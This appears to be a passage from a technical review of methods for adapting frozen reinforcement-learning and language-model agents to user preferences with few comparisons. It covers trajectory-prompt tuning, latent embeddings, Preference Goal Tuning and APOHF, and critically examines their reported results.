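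They also retested the ranking method of Hu and colleagues. Every method had 250 rollouts, which ZO-RankSGD used for 50 updates with five candidates each. Hill climbing, a simpler search, keeps a random change only if it helps. The results below are for five-step prompts. The bandit row uses Thompson sampling, which tries each option about as often as that option seems likely to be the best.

| Method | Cheetah speed, training tasks | Cheetah speed, new tasks | Ant direction, new tasks | Pick-and-place, new tasks |
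|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning | −44.8 | −64.8 | 363.9 | 502.8 |
| Hill climbing | −40.0 | −53.8 | 355.8 | 560.9 |
| ZO-RankSGD | −43.6 | −59.9 | 383.6 | 503.6 |
| Bandit | −33.6 | −29.3 | 466.1 | 551.3 |

ZO-RankSGD improved on the untuned prompt in every column, but only slightly in two, and hill climbing beat it in three. The bandit did much better on the new speed and direction tasks. The scores vary widely between tasks and seeds, so small differences in the table mean little. They may also slightly understate ZO-RankSGD's performance, because they come from the last ten rollouts, when the method was apparently still trying perturbed prompts.

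The distance calculation would predict small gains. For a 120-number prompt and an ideal bowl-shaped objective, 50 error-free rankings of five candidates leave about half of the original distance to the optimum. The cheetah prompts may be slightly longer, since Wang and colleagues list 20 state numbers per step for these tasks instead of the standard 17, which would make a five-step prompt 135 numbers long.

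In the point task, ZO-RankSGD moved prompts towards the goal but sometimes overshot it and produced prompts unlike any recording. With a single excerpt, it scored −0.6, compared with 0.0 without tuning, 5.8 for hill climbing and 8.9 to 9.9 for the bandit's variants, where 10 is the optimum. Rietz and colleagues also ran ZO-RankSGD on this task for about five times as many rollouts. This could help show whether the rollout budget had limited its score, but they published only the learning curve, without a final score.

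Selection also works on collections of mixed quality. On one point task, Rietz and colleagues mixed expert recordings with very poor ones. When 10% were expert recordings, random excerpts scored −40.8 and the best bandit variant scored 7.3. The bandit variant's score rose to 9.4 with 20% expert recordings and fell to −3.8 with none, because there were no good excerpts to select.

The bandit's exploration rule has to be chosen carefully. A simple rule that usually picks the excerpt with the highest prediction, and occasionally a random one, scored −76.5 on the training speeds, far worse than no tuning. All the variants also learned from exact rewards. A user would instead have to provide the equivalent of 250 scores, or about 17 rankings of 15 items each. Rankings from different queries aren't directly comparable, but including the previous winner in each new query would link them.

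### Agents trained to use better prompts

Other methods change how the agent uses its prompt, which requires control over pretraining. Wang and colleagues use hierarchical prompts with two parts. The first is a global token that summarises a whole demonstration by averaging over its steps. For the second, the program looks up the three steps in the demonstration that most resemble the current situation at each moment, averages them and adds the result to the agent's input.

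This agent scored −26.7 on target speed and 959.4 on direction, against −39.5 and 941.5 for ranking-based tuning. It did better in six of seven families. But the agent learned to use these prompts during training, so the results don't show what a user could do with an existing frozen agent.

The reported benefit of tuning also depends on which untuned baseline is used. Wang and colleagues report the same tuned scores as Hu and colleagues for the two cheetah tasks, but their untuned agent scored −37.9 on target speed, compared with −43.5 for Hu and colleagues' agent. Against the −37.9 baseline, tuning appears to make the agent 1.6 points worse instead of 4 points better.

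When parts of the prompt were removed one at a time, losing the global token lowered the score on direction from 959.4 to 680.8, because the agent failed to identify running forwards as the task. On target speed, where the tasks are more alike, losing the step-by-step guidance lowered the score from −26.7 to −47.8, a larger drop than losing the global token caused.

Two papers from 2026 change where the prompt comes from. One of them, *Lyapunov-Guided Self-Alignment* (2026), takes fragments of trajectories that its own algorithm generates and uses them as prompts at run time to make a decision transformer behave more safely. Fragments of 3, 5 and 10 steps worked about equally well, but combining five fragments led to higher safety costs than using one. Longer prompts didn't consistently help Xu and colleagues' agent either. On ant direction, it scored 409.8 with a two-step prompt and 323.8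 with a forty-step prompt.

*Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) puts the preferences in the agent's context, which removes the need for a separate update rule. The agent pretrains on many problems, each containing pairs of actions labeled with which one was preferred, and must then find the best action in a new problem. However, in one test it had 200 steps to find the best of 20 options, and 200 comparisons is about five times as many as participants in Shankar and colleagues' study completed in half an hour.

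None of these methods has solved prompt selection. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still lists it and generalisation to unfamiliar tasks as the main issues for agents that take trajectory prompts.

### Using the first few queries

The evidence favours starting from a recording of competent behaviour, even if it doesn't show exactly what the user wants. Suppose there are recordings of the cheetah running at speeds 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and so on up to 2.9. Running the agent once with a prompt from each recording gives 15 rollouts. If the agent copies the speeds faithfully, a single query is enough for the user to find a rollout within 0.1 of any desired speed between 0 and 3. A local search that starts from a prompt for speed 0.5 could use up the whole query budget without getting within 0.1 of speed 2.

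An excerpt's information about the task matters more than how polished the excerpt is. *A Minimalist Prompt for Zero-Shot Policy Learning* reports that a decision transformer given only the task's parameters, such as its goal, generalises at least as well as one given a demonstration. The demonstration apparently helps mostly by revealing those parameters. An excerpt from the middle of a run, when the cheetah has reached its target speed, should therefore make a better prompt than its first steps from a standstill, which probably look similar whatever the target speed.

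The candidates in the first query should differ in behaviour, and prompts with very different numbers can still behave alike. The program can simulate 50 or 100 prompts without the user having to watch, measure speed, height and falls, and show the user the 15 that differ most. If all 15 are equally bad, looking for other recordings is better than starting a local search from one of the 15.

The program could keep the best three prompts after the first ranking and show five variations of each in the next query. The order within each group of five gives a direction for improving that prompt, and the order across groups shows which of the three is best so far. But for a 120-number prompt, ranking five candidates makes only about a quarter as much progress as ranking 15. One or two such rounds are probably enough before dropping the weaker prompts.

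A rollout that the user likes can become the next prompt, which avoids creating recordings that the robot could never have produced. But a trajectory prompt includes returns-to-go, and a user who only ranks rollouts has not defined a reward from which to calculate them. In the speed task, if the best rollout ran at 1.9, the program can label it as a successful attempt at 1.9, with returns close to 0, the target return the agent normally receives. An unhurried gait has no such label, so the program would have to copy the returns from a similar recording and check that the agent still behaves as expected.

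## Searching a smaller space, or using gradients through the frozen policy

A ranking search uses most of its queries to find which changes to the prompt matter. A user can avoid some of these queries if pretraining has already reduced the prompt to a few numbers that capture how behaviours differ, because the labels are then needed only to locate one point in a small space. If the agent's weights are available, a program can also calculate how each number in the prompt affects the agent's actions, so the labels are needed only to determine which actions to encourage. Both approaches keep the agent frozen, but they require its developer to provide more than the ability to run it.

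### Sixteen numbers for a way of moving

*Latent Embedding Adaptation for Human Preference Alignment in Diffusion Planners* (Ng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds a small space of this kind. A diffusion planner works like the image generators described earlier, but turns random numbers into a sequence of states and actions instead of a picture. The paper's planner also takes a preference latent embedding, a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1 that influences what kind of movement it plans.

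The embedding and the planner develop together during pretraining, which uses recorded movements without any rewards:

1. The program takes a full recording and hides the part that the planner will have to reproduce, so the embedding can't simply contain the answer.
2. A small network layer converts the state and action at each remaining step into 16 numbers.
3. The program averages these over time and squeezes each average into the range from 0 to 1. The result is the embedding.
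4. The planner receives the embedding and a noisy version of the hidden part, and learns to remove the noise.

The planner removes noise more accurately if the embedding indicates what kind of movement to expect, so similar movements tend to have similar embeddings. Ng and colleagues plotted the embeddings of 1,000 recordings from each dataset. In one type of dataset, recordings with low, medium and high returns formed separate clusters, and in another the groups blended gradually into each other.

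To adapt the planner, a user compares pairs of existing recordings, so the robot doesn't have to run at all. The program then freezes the planner and starts from random embeddings. Over 5,000 steps of gradient descent, it looks for one embedding, z_w, that best helps the planner reconstruct the winning recordings, and another, z_l, that does the same for the losing ones. At each step of planning, it computes the planner's noise prediction ε under both and combines them as

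ε(z_w) + u(ε(z_w) − ε(z_l)).

This is the same kind of extrapolation that Dong and colleagues used to strengthen system prompts, but much weaker, with u = 0.02. (A further term of the same form moves the prediction away from what the planner would do with no embedding.)

By the earlier distance calculation, halving the distance to the best prompt takes about 33 pairwise comparisons when searching over 16 numbers, compared with 260 when searching over 120. Ng and colleagues need even less feedback from the user because they also use gradients.

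They tested the method on six datasets of simulated hopping, running and walking robots, with 10, 25, 50 or 100 labelled pairs. A program labelled each pair by choosing the run with the higher return. The adapted planner beat the unadapted one even with 10 pairs, whereas retraining the weights on so few labels often made the planner worse. Fifty pairs were generally enough, although one hopping dataset needed 100. The choice of when to stop training also mattered less for the embedding, whose performance stayed stable after a small drop, while retrained planners deteriorated quickly after 30,000 updates.

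A preference for high returns is easy to find because it amounts to a single direction in the embedding space. Embeddings of 2 numbers worked nearly as well as embeddings of 16 or 32, which suggests that the task didn't need finer distinctions.

The fitting step also makes limited use of each comparison. It imitates the winners, and a winner only has to beat one randomly chosen recording. If half the recordings come from an expert, about three quarters of the winners will be expert recordings, and imitating them works well. But if only 2% of the recordings show the gait the user wants, a random pair will include one about 4% of the time, so 100 pairs will yield about four winners with the right gait and 96 that were only the better of two unsuitable recordings. Using the losing embedding could help correct this, but in the experiments it improved scores by only 1% to 3%. Users with unusual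 tastes would need a program to choose the pairs for them.

A trial with three people is closer to the intended use. Ng and colleagues pretrained a planner on 750 successful runs of a walking robot with deliberately varied gaits. Each person labelled 100 pairs and wrote down what they were looking for. One wanted gentle hopping with moderately fast strides, and another wanted the body upright with the front knee bent. Each person then watched runs from this method and the two best alternatives, and chose the ones that best matched their description. This method received the vast majority of votes.

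Making 100 comparisons is a reasonable amount of effort. It would take 5 to 8 minutes at the speed of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, but more than an hour at the speed of the participants in Shankar and colleagues' study. Three people are too few to estimate the success rate reliably, and the planner had trained on the same varied collection of gaits the users chose from.

### Weights on named objectives

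*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) uses a space in which every number has a meaning, unlike the numbers in an embedding. Its agent searches simulated houses for an object, and the agent's prompt is a list of five weights that add up to 1. The weights are for saving time, taking a short path, exploring the house, looking at many objects and staying safe. A user who doesn't want to wake a child would put most of the weight on safety.

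The agent learned to follow the weights through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by reward. At the start of each attempt, the program drew random weights, gave them to the agent and rewarded it according to the weighted sum of the five objectives. After 130 million steps in 10,000 houses, one network could handle any combination of weights, and Hwang and colleagues then froze it.

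Its behaviour follows the weights, but this can make it less successful at the task. With equal weights, the safety score was 0.77 and the agent found the object in 60% of attempts. When safety had four times the weight of each other objective, the safety score rose to 0.83 and the success rate fell to 50%. Favouring exploration of the house raised the success rate to 68%. With 100 attempts per setting, differences of this size could partly be due to chance.

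A program can estimate a user's weights from comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model described earlier, treating the weighted sum of objectives as each run's hidden value. Hwang and colleagues also tried showing the user two groups of runs, each made with its own weights, and asking which group is better. Each answer rules out part of the space of weights.

They collected feedback from people for five scenarios and used cosine similarity to compare the estimated weights with weights that human experts had chosen. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of weights have the same proportions. For some of the estimates, participants also saw a scenario with two runs, one made for that scenario and one for another, and picked the more suitable run. Guessing would pick the matching run 50% of the time.

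| Feedback | Answers | Runs shown | Similarity to experts' weights | Matched to the right scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run against one | 20 | 40 | 0.356 | not tested |
| One run against one | 50 | 100 | 0.358 | 55.2% |
| One run against one | 500 | 1,000 | 0.897 | not tested |
| Two runs against two | 10 | 40 | 0.793 | not tested |
| Two runs against two | 25 | 100 | 0.935 | 65.0% |
| Five runs against five | 4 | 40 | 0.682 | not tested |
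| Five runs against five | 10 | 100 | 0.862 | 58.8% |
| One demonstration | 1 | 0 | 0.707 | 55.6% |
| One written instruction | 1 | 0 | 0.614 | 60.0% |

Estimating the weights from fifty ordinary comparisons did worse than using no comparisons and weighting all five objectives equally. Equal weights would have a similarity of at least 0.447 to any weights the experts could have chosen, while the estimate reached only 0.358. The published concentration figures suggest that these estimates put nearly all the weight on a single objective. The method itself may be responsible, because when two runs differ only slightly, the likelihood of the user's answer is almost linear in the weights, and a linear function is highest at an edge of the allowed range. A small search space therefore doesn't guarantee that a few labels will be enough.

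Comparing groups of two runs worked much better than comparing single runs for the same amount of viewing. A single run can look careless just because the room was cramped, and a second run makes this less misleading. In Hwang and colleagues' theory, larger groups are more reliable, and groups of about five bring the chance of ruling out the wrong region below 5%. In the experiment, groups of two did better than groups of five, probably because 100 runs then give 25 answers instead of 10. Group comparison also used a different estimation method, so showing more runs at once may not explain all of the improvement.

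The human judgements are less impressive than the similarity scores. The best estimate led to the right match in only 65% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. A single written instruction, which ChatGPT converted into weights, reached 60% without the user watching any runs. When the objectives have names, as they do here, it makes sense to start with an instruction and use comparisons to correct it.

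### Feedback as the prompt

Both methods above must still fit numbers for each new user. Lau, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Adaptation via In-Context Preference Learning*, removed that step with the Preference Pretrained Transformer. Its prompt contains each earlier question, the answer the user preferred and the one they rejected. For a new question, the network offers two answers, the user picks one, and the program adds the result to the prompt.

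During pretraining, the network learns from the histories of several groups of users to predict which answer someone with a given history would prefer. It therefore learns to use each choice as evidence about which group a person resembles.

Lau and colleagues tested this on a very small problem. They simulated three groups of users, each with its own fixed ranking of four possible answers. A six-layer transformer interacted with each simulated user for 15 turns, and its choices improved as the history grew. It consistently beat an alternative that trained one network per group and searched 100 mixtures of the three for the best one. It also did better for a user whose preferences mixed those of the three groups.

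Fifteen turns are generous for this problem, because four answers have only 24 possible orders and five well-chosen, error-free comparisons are enough to identify any of them. The test questions also came from the training set. Lau and colleagues used no language model and no real users, so their experiment demonstrates the mechanism but not how many choices a person would need to make with a realistic agent.

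### Preferences outside the space

A small search space fixes in advance which preferences users can express. Suppose a user doesn't want Hwang and colleagues' robot to enter the bedrooms. None of the five weights covers this. The program will still return the weights that best explain the user's answers. These might favour short paths, in which case the robot will take short paths even through bedrooms. More comparisons would reduce the uncertainty in these weights without making them any more suitable.

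A preference can fall outside the space even when it involves only familiar objectives. Hwang and colleagues assume that preferences stay constant and combine the objectives linearly, so no single set of weights can describe someone who wants the robot to hurry in the kitchen but take care in the nursery. An embedding can select only from movements that the planner learned to produce, and a network that has learned three groups of users may misread someone from a fourth. A useful check is to hold back a few of the user's comparisons. If the best point in the space predicts them hardly better than chance, the user's preference probably lies outside it, or their answers are very inconsistent.

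Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, also learned from earlier tasks but avoided this restriction by retraining the policy. They pretrained a reward model, a network that predicts how much a person would like each action, on comparisons from 10 earlier robot tasks. The aim was to find weights that a few steps of gradient descent could adapt to a new task. For each new task, they trained a robot policy by reinforcement learning, using rewards from the adapted model.

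On six new simulated tasks, with a program labelling the comparisons, this used a twentieth as many comparisons as an earlier method, PEBBLE, and solved almost all of the tasks. But PEBBLE had needed 25,000 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250.

Hejna and Sadigh also trained policies from real people's answers on four simpler tasks. Their program chose the pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed most. Such pairs are the most informative in theory, but the two clips often looked identical to people, so the researchers had to include more randomly chosen pairs and let users skip questions. Any method that selects its own queries could have the same problem.

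A retrained policy can learn new movements, but the reward model still reflects its earlier tasks. In the door-closing task, it rewarded the robot for grasping the handle first, while PEBBLE made some progress by slamming the arm into the door. Hejna and Sadigh expect that training a reward model from scratch would work better for tasks very different from the earlier ones.

### Adjusting the goal by gradient descent

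A developer who hasn't built a small space in advance can still save labels by using the frozen policy's gradients. *Preference Goal Tuning* (Zhao, Lian and colleagues, 2024) does this with two agents that play Minecraft. GROOT takes a video of someone playing as its instruction, and STEVE-1 takes text. Each agent encodes its instruction as a vector, called the latent goal, which guides every action. The method adjusts only the 512 numbers in this vector.

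Each round has four steps:

1. Run the frozen agent many times with the current goal.
2. Label the best runs as preferred and the worst as rejected. An early version of the paper lists 500 runs, of which the program kept the best 150 and the worst 150. The current version lists 180 of each.
3. Pair preferred runs with rejected ones at random, and change the goal so that the preferred runs become more likely relative to the rejected ones. Reshuffle the pairs and repeat.
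4. Use the new goal to collect fresh runs for the next round.

Scores kept improving for up to three rounds. At 500 rollouts per round, three rounds would take 1,500 rollouts, which is manageable in a game but difficult on a physical robot.

The third step uses the loss function of direct preference optimisation, a common method for training language models on comparisons. Let g be the goal under adjustment and g_ref the goal that produced the runs. For any run, the agent's network gives the probability of each action under either goal. Let R be the sum, over all the actions in the run, of

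log[ π(action | state, g) / π(action | state, g_ref) ].

R is positive if the new goal makes the run more likely and negative if it makes the run less likely. The game's own randomness doesn't appear because it is the same under both goals. For a preferred run w and a rejected run l, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−β(R_w − R_l))),

with β set to 0.6 in the Minecraft experiments.

Before any adjustment the two goals are identical, so R is 0 for every run and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose a change to the goal makes the preferred run three times as likely and the rejected run half as likely. Then R_w − R_l is log 6, or 1.79, and the loss falls to 0.29. The pair now affects the next update about half as strongly as it did at the start, so pairs that the goal doesn't yet separate have more influence.

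### Why a label goes further here

ZO-RankSGD has to try a change to the prompt to find its effect. With gradients, a program can use existing runs to calculate how changing each of the 512 numbers would alter the probability of every action in those runs. The user only has to say whether a run was good or bad.

This is consistent with the earlier limit on searches without prior information. Three hundred good-or-bad labels carry at most 300 bits, which alone is too little to guarantee halving the distance in 512 dimensions, but the frozen network also provides information about which directions are promising.

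The rejected runs are essential. Zhao and colleagues also tried adjusting the goal to imitate only the preferred runs. On collecting obsidian, this lowered the success rate from 42.0% to 18.2%, whereas using both kinds of run raised it to 57.2%. Good and bad runs share many actions, such as walking and looking around, and imitation reinforces these along with the useful ones. Comparing the runs largely cancels out the shared actions.

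Random pairing introduces some noise. If the preferred run started next to a forest and the rejected one in a desert, the pair partly rewards whatever the agent does near trees. These differences in starting position tend to average out over many pairs, but someone who can label only a few dozen runs would do better to compare runs that start from the same place.

The derivation of the loss also assumes that some goal g* produces exactly the ideal distribution of runs, in which better runs are more common by a factor that grows exponentially with their quality. This is a reasonable approximation when all the weights can change, but there may be no such goal when the network is frozen and only 512 numbers can change. In that case, the method finds the goal that best fits the labels, which may not be close to what the user wanted.

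### What the average gains hide

Tuning the goal improved GROOT by 72.0% and STEVE-1 by 81.6% on average across 17 tasks. In changed surroundings, such as a different landscape or a different tool, the gains were 73.8% and 36.9%. These tests used the game's reward to identify good runs. Zhao and colleagues also tuned five different starting instructions, and after several rounds each one outperformed the best reference video a person had selected.

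The averages are of relative gains, so tasks the agent almost always failed before tuning can dominate them. Success with flint rose only from 1.2% to 7.4%, but that is a gain of more than 500%, which alone adds about 30 percentage points to an average over 17 tasks. STEVE-1's success at enchanting and combat stayed at 0, so the relative gain there is undefined. Its success at hunting fell from 2.9% to 1.0%. Going by the published settings, that would be a drop from 29 successes in 1,000 test runs to 5 in 500, which is probably not due to chance alone.

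The results are less impressive on the six tasks for which Zhao and colleagues also retrained GROOT's weights. The figures for wood and mining are average rewards, and the others are success rates in percent.

| Task | Untuned | Tuned goal | All weights retrained | Changed surroundings: untuned | Changed: tuned goal | Changed: all weights | Changed: LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect wood | 3.14 | 3.62 | 3.46 | 3.88 | 4.22 | 4.04 | 4.09 |
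| Use a stonecutter | 31.0 | 44.6 | 62.2 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 21.2 | 19.8 |
| Mine | 4.91 | 6.58 | 6.00 | 3.90 | 5.38 | 4.77 | 5.17 |
| Hunt | 31.2 | 39.8 | 39.8 | 20.8 | 21.6 | 21.0 | 24.6 |
| Pumpkin | 48.3 | 57.8 | 58.4 | 16.6 | 25.8 | 22.2 | 19.6 |
| Collect obsidian | 42.0 | 57.2 | 62.2 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.0 | 10.6 |

Tuning in familiar surroundings produced an average relative gain of 29% on these tasks. The overall average is 72%, so the other eleven tasks must have improved by about 95% on average, presumably because several started from very low scores.

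### Comparison with retraining

The ICML 2026 abstract of *Preference Goal Tuning* reports that the method beats full fine-tuning by 13.4% in changed surroundings. This figure matches the geometric mean of the table's six ratios of tuned-goal to full fine-tuning results, so it apparently describes GROOT on six tasks, not all 17. Without the obsidian task, where the tuned goal succeeds 8.2% of the time and full fine-tuning 6.0%, the advantage would be about 9%.

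None of the four differences in success rate is clearly larger than chance would produce if each figure comes from 500 runs. But the tuned goal did better on all six tasks, which would happen only once in 64 times if the two methods were equally good. The advantage is probably real but small. In familiar surroundings, retraining did as well or better on four of the six tasks, and much better on the stonecutter.

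The tuned goal's advantage over LoRA, calculated in the same way, is only 2%, and LoRA was better at hunting and collecting obsidian. A single network trained on all six tasks together was also about as good as the six tuned goals. The results therefore show that tuning 512 numbers can achieve about as much in new surroundings as tuning LoRA's 393,000, but they don't show that freezing the weights is necessary for coping with those surroundings.

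Freezing has a clearer benefit when an agent learns one task after another, because the program can store a separate goal for each. Zhao and colleagues retrained GROOT on four tasks in sequence using four methods, three of them meant to prevent forgetting. The retrained agent then made a crafting table in changed surroundings between 5.8% and 9.0% of the time, compared with 18.4% with a tuned goal.

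Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Online-to-Offline RL for Agent Alignment*, found a corresponding risk in retraining on people's preferences. When they abruptly switched a game agent to a reward learned from a small amount of human play, the agent lost existing skills. Moving gradually from the old reward to the new one helped, and their method aligned agents better than standard fine-tuning on 17 of 21 tasks.

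### The test with human judges

Zhao and colleagues used human labels for only one task, in which GROOT had to climb a hillside step by step. Because labelling was expensive, they used 40 preferred and 40 rejected runs. They then had people rank runs from the different versions of the agent, and turned the rankings into scores with TrueSkill, a system for rating game players.

The original agent scored 24.8, the fully retrained one 25.4 and the one with the tuned goal 26.0, each with an uncertainty of about 0.9. The tuned goal's lead of 1.2 over the original means winning about 58% of comparisons under TrueSkill's usual settings. The tuned goal also led the original by 0.9 in changed surroundings, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 on each score. Both results favour the tuned goal, but neither establishes that 80 human labels improved the agent.

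Robots would need a version that uses even fewer runs, because each run takes time and may damage something. Zhao and colleagues' current settings for OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot arm, list only 10 preferred and 10 rejected runs.

### Did tuning bring out a new skill?

In an early version of *Preference Goal Tuning*, Zhao and colleagues make the stronger claim that pretraining had already given GROOT the ability to complete a task with a trident, and that only a suitable prompt was missing. They concluded this because GROOT could not complete the task when its instruction was an ordinary gameplay video, but sometimes succeeded after tuning.

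The researchers got this result by recording 20 human demonstrations and adjusting the goal to imitate them. They did not use preferences because no run had succeeded, so there were no good runs to prefer. The experiment suggests that the agent was capable of the behaviour, but a user who could only rank the agent's own runs would not have found it. If every run earns a reward of 0, no run is better than another, and the labels contain no information. STEVE-1's results at enchanting and combat fit this explanation.

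The evidence that tuning was responsible is also thin. Zhao and colleagues report several successes but no success rate. An agent that succeeds once in 200 attempts has a 61% chance of failing 100 times in a row, so a rare skill can look absent. A good control would give GROOT each of the 20 recordings as its instruction, without any tuning. If that worked too, the original video was a poor prompt. The current version of the paper leaves out the trident test.

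### Choosing a method

The choice depends first on what access the developer gives users. If they can set the agent's embedding but can't compute gradients, they can still search the embedding space with the ranking rule described earlier. If they can compute gradients but have no small space to search, tuning the goal is the natural option, provided that the agent already does what they want in some of its runs.

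| Method | Access needed | Labels | Numbers searched | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking-based prompt tuning (Hu and colleagues) | Running the agent under chosen prompts | 20 rankings of 15 runs, possibly 200 | 120 for the cheetah | Selects a nearby behaviour |
| Preference latent embeddings (Ng and colleagues) | Planner pretrained with an embedding, and its gradients | 10 to 100 comparisons of existing recordings | 16 for winners and 16 for losers | Selects a way of moving found in the training data |
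| Promptable Behaviors (Hwang and colleagues) | Agent trained to follow weights, and a measure of each objective | 25 comparisons between groups of two runs | 5 weights that add up to 1 | Re-weights known objectives |
| Preference Pretrained Transformer (Lau and colleagues) | Agent pretrained on feedback histories | Up to 15 simulated choices | None, since the feedback is the prompt | Selects among known groups of users and their mixtures |
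| Preference Goal Tuning (Zhao and colleagues) | Gradients through the frozen agent, and many runs | 300 to 360 labelled runs per round, or 80 with human judges | 512 | Makes an existing skill more reliable |
| Few-shot preference learning (Hejna and Sadigh) | Data from related tasks, and a simulator for retraining | About 1,250 simulated comparisons to open a drawer | All the policy's weights | Can teach a new skill related to earlier tasks |

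## Adapting language-model agents through written prompts

Many agents are language models that can search the web, run code or make bookings, and most users can only send them text and read what comes back. To adapt such an agent, a second language model, here called the writer, drafts alternative prompts in English. The user compares how the agent behaves under different drafts, and a selection rule decides which drafts to show next. A program can't produce these drafts by adding random noise, because a noisy version of "ask before you book anything" wouldn't be a usable instruction, and it can't follow gradients without the agent's weights.

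Distance from the starting point is much less of an obstacle here than in a search over vectors, because rewriting one sentence can change an agent's behaviour a lot. *Prompt Optimization with Human Feedback* (Lin, Dai and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ChatGPT labelled sentences as positive or negative. It got 0% right with the instruction "provide negative responses to the given inputs" and 90% right with "provide the sentiment (positive/negative) of the given inputs". Most rewrites have a much smaller effect, and some behaviours hardly respond to instructions at all. But if a suitable sentence exists and the writer has drafted it, the program can switch to it from any starting prompt. The pool of drafts therefore limits the search, as do the range of behaviours that prompts can produce in the agent and the ranking budget.

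### Predicting which draft the user will like

Lin and colleagues' method, APOHF (automated prompt optimisation with human feedback), works as follows:

1. The user supplies a first prompt or some examples of the task, and the writer drafts a pool of prompts from them. In the main experiment, ChatGPT saw five random input-output pairs at a time and guessed the instruction behind them, until the pool held 200 guesses.
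2. A pretrained text model converts each prompt into an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. A small neural network h learns to predict each prompt's appeal from its embedding.
4. The program picks two prompts, runs the language model under each and asks the user which response is better. It then retrains the network on all the answers so far.

The network's training loss has the same form as the one for tuning a latent goal, but here it adjusts the network that predicts appeal and leaves the agent alone:

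Σ log(1 + e^(−(h(winner) − h(loser)))) + λ‖θ‖².

The sum covers all past comparisons, θ stands for the network's weights, and the last term keeps them small.

The first prompt in each pair, x₁, is the one with the highest predicted appeal. The second is the prompt x that maximises

h(x) + ν · s(x), where s(x)² = (∇h(x) − ∇h(x₁))ᵀ V⁻¹ (∇h(x) − ∇h(x₁)).

∇h(x) describes how the prediction for x would change if the network's weights changed, and V accumulates the corresponding differences for all the pairs the user has seen. So s(x) is large when we can tell little from the user's earlier answers about how x compares with the favourite. Suppose one rival has a predicted appeal of 1.8 and an uncertainty s of 0.1, and another has a predicted appeal of 1.2 and an uncertainty of 0.9. With ν = 1 they total 1.9 and 2.1, so the user sees the second, which is probably worse but might be much better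 than predicted. When Lin and colleagues set ν to 0, or chose pairs at random, the results got worse.

This rule comes from research on dueling bandits, problems in which the player tries two options at a time and learns only which one won. In *Neural Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Dai and colleagues (2024) prove a bound on regret for a very similar rule. Regret is the total amount by which the chosen options fall short of the best one over T rounds. It grows at most roughly in proportion to D√T, where D reflects how many independent ways the network has of telling the options apart. If D grows more slowly than √T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The proof requires a very wide network, whereas APOHF's has two hidden layers of 32 units. Verma and colleagues also tested their algorithms only on synthetic data.

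Lin and colleagues ran APOHF for 150 comparisons on each of 30 simple language tasks. They published the average score only as a curve, which stays clearly above the curves for random search and two other bandit methods. The number of comparisons needed varies from task to task.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Partway | Last reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the second letter of a word | 0% | 0% after 2 comparisons | 100% after 4 |
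| Give the opposite of a word | 45% | 45% after 5 | 70% after 10 |
| Sort words alphabetically | 40% | 75% after 30 | 85% after 60 |
| Pick out the animals in a list | 0% | 0% after 30 | 95% after 60 |
| Pick the larger animal | 30% | 55% after 60 | 100% after 120 |
| Label a sentence's sentiment | 0% | 0% after 60 | 90% after 120 |

After 20 comparisons, a user would have had a perfect prompt for the first task and a useless one for the last. The slow tasks may have the same problem as flat regions in a vector search. If most of the pool scores 0%, most comparisons are between two failures, and the choice between them is random.

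These experiments simulated the user's choices and had no human participants. A program calculated each prompt's accuracy on 20 questions, rescaled the scores to a standard deviation of 10, and used the Bradley-Terry model to simulate which of two prompts the user would choose. With this scaling, when two prompts are one standard deviation apart, the simulated user chooses the worse one about once in 22,000 comparisons.

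A real user sees only one response from each prompt, and so judges the prompts much less reliably. Suppose two prompts give the right answer 70% and 45% of the time, with independent errors. The better prompt alone is right on 38.5% of questions, the worse one alone is right on 13.5%, and the user has to guess on the rest. The better prompt therefore wins 62.5% of comparisons, even if the user recognises every correct answer. By the inverse-square rule for unreliable judges, this user needs about 16 times as many comparisons as one who always identifies the better prompt. Lin and colleagues also found that APOHF's advantage shrank as they made the answers noisier, until all the methods did about equally well.

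### How many comparisons a pool needs

Suppose the writer drafts 64 prompts, the user never makes a mistake, and one prompt's appeal doesn't help predict another's. Finding the best prompt then takes 63 comparisons, because each comparison produces one loser and each of the 63 inferior prompts has to lose at least once before the program can rule it out. A knockout tournament uses exactly 63, with 32 comparisons in the first round and then 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

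Finding the best of 64 unrelated prompts takes 63 comparisons, even though naming one of them takes only 6 bits, because comparing two prompts provides no information about the other 62. If similar prompts have similar appeal, far fewer comparisons are needed. Suppose the prompts differ only in how often they tell a travel-planning agent to ask questions, and the user's liking rises to a single peak and then falls as the questions become more frequent. The program can order the prompts by that frequency and ask the user to compare the 32nd with the 33rd. The peak must be on the winner's side, so one answer rules out half the pool, and six answers find the best prompt.

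Those six comparisons are hard for a person, however, because the prompts in each are nearly identical. Comparing less similar prompts is easier but rules out fewer candidates. The program also needs a measure of similarity that reflects what matters to the user. APOHF relies on the embeddings for this, which can be misleading. The two sentiment instructions, for example, share most of their words and probably have fairly similar embeddings, but one fails completely.

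If the drafts are unrelated, showing more of them at once reduces the number of queries. Finding the best of 64 takes 63 queries with pairs. Picking the best of six rules out five at a time, which cuts the total to 13, and picking the best of 15 cuts it to five. Reading 15 travel plans for one query is tedious, but five such queries may still be more bearable than 63 pairs. Lin and colleagues leave queries with more than two prompts to future work.

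A single wrong answer can eliminate the best prompt from a knockout, where it has to win six matches in a row. If the user is right 90% of the time, the best prompt has a 53% chance of winning the tournament. Making each match best of three raises this to 84%, but the tournament then takes about 137 comparisons on average.

### What the writer leaves out

A larger pool is more likely to contain a good prompt, but it takes longer to search. If each draft independently has a 1% chance of being suitable, the probability that a pool contains at least one suitable draft is 18% for 20 drafts, 47% for 64, and 87% for 200. Real drafts vary less than independent ones would because one model generates them all from the same request. If the user wants every afternoon of a trip left free but the request doesn't mention it, perhaps none of 200 drafts will mention it either. The user's comparisons will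 then only identify the draft that gives the least crowded itinerary.

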